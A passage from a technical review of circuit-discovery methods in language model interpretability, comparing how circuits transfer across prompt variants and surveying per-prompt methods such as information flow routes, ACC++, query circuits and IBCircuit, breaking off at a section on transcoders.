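In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested what happens when a dataset deliberately mixes two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model has to recall which object is in which box. A prompt might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the", and the answer is "medicine". They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

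The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than the corrupted baseline. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

The mixed circuit could do this because discovery had mostly combined parts of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of those circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The faithfulness scores did not reveal that the circuit was a combination.

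Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of the nine they tested with plain EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging can also lose one of the tasks almost entirely.

### Transfer between variants of one task

The mixture experiment shows that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms, but addition and entity binding are obviously different tasks. Rai and colleagues therefore created 32 variants of four familiar tasks, changing complexity, syntax or subject matter. For example, they might add a third person to an IOI sentence or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

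They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from chance differences between samples of test prompts. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
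| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding makes up about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals reflect that task more than tasks in general. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list, every circuit transferred.

Most pairs transferred in only one direction. In Llama, the circuit from IOI sentences with three people scored 0.98 on sentences with two people, where the two-person circuit itself scored 0.90. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person sentences. The model may use everything on the harder sentences that it uses on the easier ones, plus more, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap.

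One of the largest drops came from changing the position of the item that the prompt asked about. Each prompt listed eight items in boxes. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall the eighth item, the circuit found on prompts about that item scored 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts about the first item scored 0.27. The first-item circuit scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on items two to seven, so the drop was abrupt. The last item is closest to the question, and the model may have a way of retrieving it that does not work for earlier items.

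In the opposite direction, the eighth-item circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, compared with 0.80 for the first-item circuit. By the shortfall measure, this is a successful transfer, although both scores differ from the full model's by about 0.2.

The seven pairs with no transfer are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. In all three models, circuits failed to transfer in either direction between IOI sentences with names and IOI sentences with letters in place of the names. In GPT-2 Small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on sentences with letters, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on sentences with names, where the name circuit scored 0.73.

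Some of the other failures are less convincing. In Qwen, the eighth-item circuit scored 0.96 on prompts about the third item, while the third-item circuit scored 1.08. The test counts this as a failure, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. The test also allows for chance only in the choice of test prompts. Different discovery prompts might have produced a different circuit, with a different shortfall. The large drops are therefore better evidence than the exact number of failures.

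A Jaccard similarity of about 0.5 between two circuits' edges is little evidence of whether one circuit can stand in for the other. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts reached only 0.58.

### Templates with almost no edges in common

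*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, by Wu, Tonin and Cevher, reports a more extreme difference in edges. They gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from various templates and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two clear groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

Differences in sentence structure may explain part of this. The templates test subject-verb agreement, but in a prompt like "The authors that the guard", the next verb must agree with the last word, "guard". In "The author from the guards", it must agree with "author", so the model has to carry information forward from an earlier position.

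Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M, and on IOI and the greater-than task in both models. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in effectively unlimited ways.

Their evidence mainly concerns edges, and they did not systematically test whether a circuit from one group of templates works on the other. They describe one failure, in which they tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. One case is not enough to tell how common such failures are.

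### A more stable scoring method

Circuits can also differ because the discovery method is unstable. Wu and colleagues developed conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) to reduce this variation. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and measures gradients along the way.

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation changed by the same amount at every step. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change that actually occurred at that step:

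score = Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · gradientₖ

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first step and from 3 to 4 in the second. The output score increases by 1 for each unit of activation up to 3, then stays flat. The gradients at the start of the two steps are 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, while CEAP gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which matches the true increase.

Wu and colleagues proved that when several branches of a network simply add to the output, CEAP ranks them in the order of their true patching effects, which EAP-IG doesn't always do. They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, one template at a time. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

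The same paper links the extreme faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues observed on individual prompts to a near-zero denominator in the score, which occurs when the full model's clean and corrupted results are almost equal. Transfer tests have the same problem. Rai and colleagues excluded a 137th pair because one variant's denominator was too small for any shortfall to be meaningful.

### Whether sparse training merges circuits

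If models use redundant circuits for different templates, a model with fewer connections might have to reuse one circuit. Wu and colleagues tested this on transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights set to zero. Training this way produces smaller circuits for each task.

These models specialise in Python code, so the tests used two coding tasks. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it had to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

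The overlap between templates increased as the models became sparser, but so did the overlap between the two tasks, and for the quotation-mark templates the increases were similar. With fewer weights, a model may use the same components for unrelated purposes, so the increased overlap between templates is not good evidence that it has merged its separate methods into one. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a closer study of what the shared components do.

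### Different edges that do the same work

Makou and colleagues kept the task and sentence structure fixed and changed only how common the words were. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target.

They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. To find circuits, they used ACDC, which automatically removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output. They ran it three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

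The circuits looked specialised because, in Pythia-1.4b, only 15.4% of the edges in the combined circuits appeared in every condition. But circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.385 and 0.366 respectively. ACDC's procedure could produce such differences by itself. If either of two edges can perform the same function, ACDC can remove one but must then keep the other, and small differences in the data may decide which one it keeps.

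To test for real specialisation, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. If the added edges were specialised for rare words, for example, they should mainly improve accuracy on rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

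In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the fully shared edges lacked. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in function.

Whole circuits, however, transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two lower-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands reached 71.7% on the lower ones. By Rai and colleagues' criterion, a gap this large might count as one-way transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the low-frequency circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the high-frequency ones.

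They also tested whether the model's internal representations were interchangeable by taking the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band and inserting it into a prompt from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. This supports a common representation, but if the activation already encodes the answer, the swap would succeed however the model had computed it.

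### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These results depend on which edges researchers leave uncorrupted when they test a circuit. Suppose an attention head has 100 outgoing edges and only one is in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and corrupts the other 99. Source-level evaluation keeps all 100, because the head is the source of at least one circuit edge.

Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look successful. Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all their conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher on the source-level test. That test also can't distinguish two circuits that use different edges from the same components, so it can't show whether those differences matter.

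A transfer test is informative only if it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. By disabling components, they confirmed directly that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. The tests found differences in both structure and function in these models.

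The control makes it less likely that the tests missed a large difference between frequency bands. But copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer are very different operations, so the tests may still have missed a smaller difference. The tests also combined all token positions and treated each component as a whole, so they could not detect specialisation at particular positions or among features within a component.

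### Circuit stability

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun gives every edge an importance score and compares the ranking of all edges between groups of prompts, which avoids having to decide which edges belong in a circuit. He calls a model's circuit stable across the groups if the average rank correlation is above a chosen threshold.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B. He varied the length of both numbers from one to eight digits, which gave 64 groups of problems. With a threshold of 0.6, the groups formed roughly five families, including those where the numbers were equally long, where the first was longer, and where the second was longer.

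At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, and as the threshold approached 1 every group became its own family. So under this measure, the number of circuits the model has for addition depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same.

Performance did differ between the families. Gemma generally added two numbers more accurately when the longer one came first, and reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This fits the idea that the model uses different methods for the two orders, but a correlation can't show that the change of circuit causes the errors.

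More stability isn't always better. Parentheses make no difference to the answer in logical expressions that contain only "not", so a model should be able to treat expressions with and without them alike. When the expressions also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, and a good model may need to process the two forms differently.

### Clean-to-clean patching

For a test on statements about sports, Sun used a form of patching that needs no corrupted prompt. It compares the model's response with a blank:

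1. The researcher runs the model on the prompt, adds padding tokens to match the length of the model's response, and stores the activations.
2. The researcher runs the model on its own response and patches in activations from the padded run.
3. Components whose replacement makes the response less probable are the ones that matter for producing it.

Sun calls this clean-to-clean patching and suggests it for open-ended text, where there may be no single right answer. The method removes the need to invent a minimal pair. But the two runs differ in everything the response contributes, including its grammar, topic and length, so the method can't isolate one behaviour.

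Sun divided the sports statements into five random groups and measured stability with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning. In both models he tested, stability was significantly higher with written reasoning. He suggests that writing out the reasoning encourages the model to break problems into familiar steps and reuse components. Longer responses may instead give the method more tokens to combine, which would make the scores less noisy even if the model reused no components. The groups were random samples of the same task, so the experiment partly measured this kind of noise, as he acknowledges.

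### Wording, position and vocabulary

The studies seem to disagree, but they varied different things and used different standards:

| Study | What changed between prompts | Comparison of edges | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Wording, number of items, queried position, type of name or label | Moderate overlap | 43 pairs both ways, 86 one way, 7 neither |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence template | Almost no overlap between two groups of templates | One example of failure |
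| Makou and colleagues | How common the words were | Little more difference between bands than between repeated runs | Broad transfer, sometimes stronger in one direction |
| Sun | Length of numbers, use of parentheses | Several families of edge rankings | None |

Changing only the vocabulary seems least likely to require a new circuit. The new words occupy the same positions and have the same relationships, so the model can move information along the same routes. Changing the structure or the queried position can alter where the information is and how far it has to move. The large drop for the eighth item fits this explanation.

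IOI with letters is a partial exception. It replaces names like "John" with labels like "Person X", and neither circuit transferred well. But this changed the structure as well as the vocabulary, because "Person X" takes more tokens than "John" and the prompt ends with "Person".

The choice of task may matter as much as the kind of change. Makou and colleagues got their main result on a copying task. Rai and colleagues also found transfer in every pair on their similar sequence-completion task, although they changed the length of the repeated pattern instead of the vocabulary. Models may use one general mechanism for copying.

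Subject–verb agreement allows a better comparison because two of the studies used it. Wu and colleagues changed the template and found almost separate sets of edges. Makou and colleagues kept the prompt form fixed, changed the frequency of the nouns, and found that the circuits transferred broadly in all five Pythia models. An edge-level transfer test between Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates is still missing. If the circuits transferred, the lack of shared edges would be another case of phantom specialisation. If they transferred in neither direction, the case for separate mechanisms would be much stronger.

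### Grouping prompts before discovery

If different prompts may use different circuits, one remedy is to sort the prompts first. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marked edges into 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar patterns.
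4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

The method doesn't use the names of the tasks or variants, but on datasets that mixed several tasks, it put examples of different tasks into different groups in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, it created seven groups, four with only IOI prompts and three with only sequence-completion prompts.

Sorting variants of a single task was harder. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups tended to produce far too many, with a median of ten when there were two or three variants. The researchers therefore set the number by hand to match the variants, but nobody would know it in advance for an unfamiliar dataset.

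Even with this help, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, clustering placed 87% to 100% of prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The new circuits clearly divided the variants between them in four of these pairs, but random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping did.

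Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms. Someone still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and it is unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group. The method also needs a corrupted prompt of equal length for every example, and the experiments used only templated prompts. A tracing method called ACC++ uses the finest possible grouping, in which every prompt has its own circuit. It has found families of similar circuits among IOI prompts.

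## Explaining a single prompt inside the original model

If a model's circuit can change with the wording of a prompt, researchers can explain each prompt separately. This removes two of the reasons for using templates, because a single prompt has no scores to average and no positions to match across a dataset. Researchers could then study prompts that real users wrote. Several methods attempt this by examining the original model, and some need no contrasting prompt. However, an explanation without a contrast may not be causal.

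### Tracing a prediction backwards

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, from 2024, replace patching with a form of accounting. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the method can work backwards from the output:

1. Start with the vector at the final position after the last layer, which determines the model's prediction.
2. Split it into the parts that add up to it.
3. Calculate the importance of each part, and keep the parts above a chosen threshold.
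4. Repeat the process for the vectors that those parts came from, down to the input tokens.

A part counts as important if it is close to the total. For a vector y that is the sum of several parts, the importance of part z is:

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z) = proximity(z) / (sum of the proximities of all the parts)

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 2) and (1, 0). The size of y is 4 + 2 = 6. The part (3, 2) differs from y by 1, so its proximity is 6 − 1 = 5. The part (1, 0) differs from y by 3 + 2 = 5, so its proximity is 6 − 5 = 1. Their importances are therefore 5/6 and 1/6.

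Ferrando and Voita first tried the method on IOI in GPT-2 Small, counting a head as active on a prompt if any of its connections stayed in the graph. Most of the active heads were already in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Several others were active on almost every prompt, although patching had not picked them out. These disappeared only when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for sentences containing three different names. The extra heads seem to do general work needed for both kinds of sentence. Without a contrast, the method lists everything that went into the prediction without showing which parts are specific to the task.

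Finding information flow routes took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes for the patching-based ACDC. Attribution patching is also far faster than ACDC, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer information flow routes. A greater advantage is that the method works on any text.

Ferrando and Voita ran the method on 1,000 sentences of web text in Llama 2-7B and found that, in most layers, the attention heads and MLPs added almost nothing to the vector at the first full stop in a text. That position functioned for later tokens much like the special marker that opens every text. This happened even in "St. Thomas", where the full stop doesn't end a sentence. Someone writing templates would have had little reason to look for this.

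The method was less effective at finding circuits, as its poor IOI result in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark showed. The parts that contribute most to a prediction don't necessarily reproduce it on their own.

### Why a head attends where it does

Information flow routes also take each head's attention weights as given. They measure what a head brought from each position, but not why it attended there. This leaves out a crucial step in IOI. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so explaining the answer requires explaining why they attend to Mary.

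Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, designed ACC++ to answer this kind of question. Before the softmax step, a head gives each pair of positions a score, which depends on the residual stream vectors at the two positions. If p is the vector at the position the head attends from, and r is the vector at the position it attends to, then:

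score = Σₖ σₖ (p · uₖ)(r · vₖ)

The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from factorising the head's weights with singular value decomposition. For each pair of directions, the score for two positions goes up if earlier components have written a large value along uₖ at one position and along vₖ at the other.

The vector p is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components. ACC++ therefore treats each component's output along each direction as a separate candidate signal, and searches for the ones that matter:

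1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. List all the candidate signals at the position the head attends from.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each signal affects the attention weight.
4. Remove the signals one by one, starting with the highest estimate, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ treats the removed signals as the explanation. It uses a similar search to find signals at the position the head attends to. If a signal came from another attention head, ACC++ repeats the search for that head, building up a circuit for the prompt. The whole process uses stored activations from a single forward pass.

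An example shows why the method measures the attention weight rather than the raw score. Suppose a head's score is 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John", and no other token matters. After the softmax, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If removing a signal lowers the score for "Mary" to 1, each name gets a weight of 0.5. If removing a different signal lowers both scores by 2, the weights stay at 0.88 and 0.12, so this second signal doesn't explain why the head attends more to "Mary".

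An earlier version of the method used the raw scores and defined its signals less precisely. Changing both reduced the average circuit on IOI from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 Small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal in words, based on passages where the signal was strong. A language model judge then tried to use the description to tell such passages from random ones. For IOI signals, the judge did better than chance on 63% of the descriptions in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Beating chance is a weak test, since even a vague description can pass it.

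In one example, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The same prompt had already been used to illustrate attribution graphs, which rely on a trained replacement for part of the model. In the ACC++ circuit, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that causes a head in layer 18 to attend to geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and brings "Austin" to the end of the prompt. But ACC++ can't explain why the MLP wrote that signal, because it only traces the causes of attention.

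### Families of IOI circuits

When each prompt has its own circuit, researchers can check whether the circuits fall into groups. Franco and colleagues did this for IOI prompts with 15 wordings. Half the prompts put the indirect object before the subject, and half put it after. They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same direction in both circuits.

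In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two families, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference within a family. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small families, grouped mostly by wording. A template that varies only the names could therefore miss variation due to name order in GPT-2 Small and variation due to wording in Pythia-160M.

Makou and colleagues found that different edges can serve the same function, so the families alone are weak evidence for different mechanisms. The signals provide further evidence, since one of the name movers in GPT-2 Small received very different signals in the two families, even though they arrived at the same token.

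The descriptions suggest why. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so marking the second name wouldn't work. The signals in this second prompt have more general descriptions, such as tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

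This account depends on automatic descriptions of one representative circuit from each family. Removing the "second item" signal from both kinds of prompt would be a firmer test. If the account is right, the model should make many more errors when the answer is the second name, but only a few more when it is the first.

Translated prompts showed a similar pattern. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by sentence template and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. Franco and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because four languages give only six pairs.

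All these prompts came from templates. ACC++ didn't need the templates to trace the circuits, but the researchers needed them to recognise what the prompts in each family had in common. With a collection of real conversations, they would have to work that out from the prompts themselves.

### Why one prompt gives noisy scores

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) stay closer to standard circuit discovery. They use EAP-IG scores to look for a small set of edges that reproduces a model's answer to a single question.

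Simply running EAP-IG on a single prompt works badly. In GPT-2 Small, circuits of 1,000 edges for individual IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. On individual astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers academic and professional subjects, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than edges chosen at random.

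Wu and Barez give two reasons. First, gradients are noisy, so an edge that carries nothing relevant can still get a high score on one prompt. Averaging over many prompts dilutes these accidental scores. Second, EAP-IG scores each edge separately, although edges can have a different effect in combination. Taking more gradient steps didn't help, which fits this explanation, since the extra steps refine the separate scores without accounting for combinations.

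### A more stable measure of faithfulness

The usual faithfulness score also becomes unreliable on single prompts, where its denominator can be close to zero or even negative. Wu and Barez propose normalised deviation faithfulness, or NDF. If b is the full model's result on the clean prompt, b′ its result on the corrupted prompt and m the circuit's result, then:

NDF = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

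NDF is 1 if the circuit exactly matches the model. It is 0 if the circuit misses by at least as much as the corruption changes the model's result. Three questions from the marketing section of MMLU show the difference. Here the result is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones:

| Question | Model, clean (b) | Model, corrupted (b′) | Circuit (m) | Usual faithfulness | NDF |
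|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the circuit's result differs from the model's by only 0.14, but the corruption changes the model's result by 0.12, so the usual score is 2.15. The circuit's NDF score is 0.

NDF doesn't solve every problem with the pair of prompts. On question 2, the model favoured the right option more strongly when it couldn't see the real question. The circuit scores 0.68 because it comes fairly close to the model's result, but the contrast is very unlikely to have isolated whatever helps the model answer correctly.

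Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 also hides information. A circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference and one that reverses it can both score 0. An average of 0.6 could mean that every circuit is moderately accurate, or that 60% are perfect and the rest fail completely.

### Sampling over paraphrases

Wu and Barez noticed that EAP-IG sometimes found a poor circuit for a prompt but a good one when they scored the edges on a paraphrase. They turned this into a method:

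1. Write nine paraphrases of the question. For MMLU, GPT-4o did this and left the answer options unchanged.
2. Score all the edges separately for the original and each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, one from each set of scores.
4. Test all ten on the original question, and keep the one with the highest NDF.

Across nine MMLU subjects, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the ten sets of scores was no better than using the original question alone, perhaps because averaging downweighted edges that mattered only for the original wording. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 0.3% of the total, reached an NDF of about 0.4 on astronomy questions.

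The best of ten circuits may just be lucky. To check this, Wu and Barez also took the best of ten random circuits for each astronomy question. These stayed at an NDF of about 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges, so luck in choosing random edges can't explain the result. But because this baseline isn't zero, an average of 0.6 is less impressive than it first appears.

Circuits from different paraphrases also shared edges. For one IOI prompt, the researchers compared the circuit for the whole dataset with circuits from the original prompt and five paraphrases. Each circuit had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all seven. This suggests that the circuits share a common core, while many other edges vary between them. Researchers should be cautious about using one of the varying edges to explain the answer.

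Wu and Barez also removed each circuit from the model and tested the remaining edges. Those edges scored poorly, which Wu and Barez take as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But the remaining edges scored just as poorly when they removed the much less faithful circuits from plain EAP-IG, so this test does little to separate good explanations from bad ones.

The researchers also ran a more practical test of whether faithful circuits help change the model. They chose 32 prompts on which GPT-2 Small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun, such as "he" after "The doctor said that". They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into more readable features, to find gender-related features in the best and worst circuits for each prompt. Setting these features to zero reduced the model's bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. However, even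 the best circuits reduced a probability gap of 0.54 by only 0.06.

### The corrupted question

Query circuits explain a single prompt, but the method also needs a corrupted version of that prompt. EAP-IG uses the corrupted prompt to score edges, the test of each circuit uses activations from it, and NDF uses the result on it as a baseline. For IOI, Wu and Barez replace the repeated name with a third name. For MMLU, they keep the answer options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

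This stock question is useful because replacing the original question with it, while keeping the options, shows how the model connects the question to the options. Mueller and colleagues' contrasts for science questions mostly showed how models handle the format. The same replacement works for any multiple-choice question, so nobody has to design a contrast for each one.

The contrast is very broad, though. For example, replacing a question about what is true of a type Ia supernova with the stock question removes the topic of supernovae, the specific type, and the request for a true statement. A circuit based on this contrast will mix the processing of all three. The stock question is also much shorter than most real ones, so its words have no natural counterparts in the original.

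Other kinds of prompt have no equally convenient substitute. A request for advice about a conflict at work, for example, has no options to keep, and deleting the question would leave nothing to answer.

### Methods that use only clean prompts

Two other methods avoid corrupted prompts in some of their steps. Neither removes the contrast completely.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou et al., 2024) divides a head's output into a "relevant" and an "irrelevant" part, then follows both through the later layers. A head ranks highly if its relevant part makes up a large share of the vectors it feeds into. On three standard tasks, the method took seconds where ACDC often took hours. Its average ROC AUC for recovering the heads in circuits found by hand was 97%, meaning that a head from the known circuit ranked above a head from outside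 it 97% of the time.

The results depend on how the method splits the product when relevant and irrelevant parts are multiplied together. Attention scores come from multiplying queries by keys. Suppose a query is 3 + 1 and a key is 2 + 1, with the relevant part first in each. Their product is 4 × 3 = 12. The method counts 3 × 2 = 6 as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, including the 5 that comes from multiplying a relevant part by an irrelevant one. A different rule could count some of that 5 as relevant.

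The contrast between prompts enters at the start, because the relevant part is the difference between the head's output on the clean prompt and its average output on a set of other prompts. Hsu and colleagues average over sentences with random names for IOI, as Wang and colleagues did, and over sentences with impossible dates for the greater-than task. The method doesn't need a matching corrupted prompt for each clean one, but someone still has to choose a suitable set of prompts to average over.

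Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, learn which components to keep by adding noise to the model. Each component gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and its output h becomes:

λh + (1 − λ) × noise

A component works almost normally when its λ is close to 1, but noise replaces nearly all of its output when λ is close to 0. Training adjusts all the λ values together to keep the model's predictions close to the original while letting as little information through as possible. The components with the highest λ values after training form the circuit. Because the values are adjusted together, the method can account for combinations that edge-by-edge scores miss.

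The training uses only clean prompts, but the noise has the same mean and variance as the component's activations across a batch of them. In a batch of IOI prompts, the next word should always be a name, so the noise may preserve that information, whereas noise from a mixed batch of web text probably wouldn't. The other prompts in the batch therefore serve as an unplanned contrast. Because the method needs a batch, Bian and colleagues also find a circuit for a task rather than for a single prompt.

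When Bian and colleagues tested their circuits, they filled in the missing components with activations from corrupted prompts. Their method recovered Wang and colleagues' heads better than the alternatives they tested, but did worse than ACDC at recovering the known greater-than circuit. They suggest that the greater-than task is harder to learn because it has many right answers. Most real requests also have many right answers, so the same problem would arise with them.

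### Contribution and causal effect

Information flow routes avoid contrasts, but a contribution is not the same as a causal effect. In the earlier example, the part (3, 2) of the vector (4, 2) has an importance of 5/6. If the later layers only respond to whether the vector's first coordinate is above 0.5, removing that part leaves (1, 0) and doesn't change the model's output.

Conversely, if (4, 2) were the sum of (5, 2) and (−1, 0), the second part would have an importance of 0 because it points away from the total. Removing it would still change the first coordinate from 4 to 5, which might change the output.

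Ferrando and Voita reply that interventions can also mislead, because other components may compensate for a disabled one. Disabling the name movers in IOI has only a small effect, so they would seem unimportant by that measure, although they supplied much of the answer in the normal run. Similarly, if two people push a car that either could move alone, both contribute, but the car keeps moving when one stops pushing.

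The reply is reasonable, but it means that the method describes what went into a prediction and doesn't show what would have happened if some part of the model had behaved differently. A researcher who wants to prevent a harmful answer needs to know the effect of such a change, because disabling a component achieves little if others take over.

ACC++ makes a causal claim without a second prompt, but it still relies on a contrast, because it compares a head's attention with and without a signal. Franco and colleagues formally define removing the signal as an intervention, which in effect sets one component's output along one direction to zero. A familiar drawback of zeroing is that ACC++ may include a component that always helps a head attend to names, whereas a contrast that swaps two names would leave it out.

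In its favour, the removal is small and works on any prompt. In tests on IOI, removing some of the selected signals barely changed the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between the vectors before and after, but it often affected the model's performance on the task. The effect on performance matters because the search only considers attention, and a head can attend to a different token without changing the answer.

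The methods therefore answer different questions, and each uses a different substitute for the activations it removes:

| Method | Question it answers | Substitute for what it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Which parts of the model contributed most to this prediction? | None, because nothing is removed |
| ACC++ | Which signals made this head attend to this token? | Zero along one direction |
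| Query circuits | Which edges are enough to reproduce this answer? | Activations from a corrupted prompt |
| Contextual decomposition | Which heads pass on the information that sets these prompts apart? | Average over a chosen set of prompts |
| Information-bottleneck masks | Which components does the model need to keep its predictions? | Noise based on a batch of prompts |

A second prompt can also clarify which question the researcher is asking. "Why did the model answer Austin?" could mean why it chose Austin over Houston, why it named a capital instead of the largest city, or why it named a city at all. A trace of the original prompt includes information relevant to all three questions but doesn't show which information answers which question.

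Explaining one prompt at a time doesn't solve the problem of long answers. Wu and Barez study only questions with one-token answers, and ACC++ starts from the logit of a particular token. One of the MMLU subjects they use is professional medicine, where the model's whole answer is a letter such as "A". A patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot will usually get several paragraphs.

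## Explaining a single prompt with transcoders

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many unrelated jobs, so a researcher can know that one of them contributed to an answer without knowing much about what it computed. Wu and Barez's query circuits have this drawback because they are built from these components. Researchers can instead replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are easier to interpret, and trace the prompt through the resulting model. This doesn't require a corrupted prompt, and researchers have tried it on poems, medical questions and code. But the explanation describes the substitute model, which may not work the way the original does.

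### Transcoders

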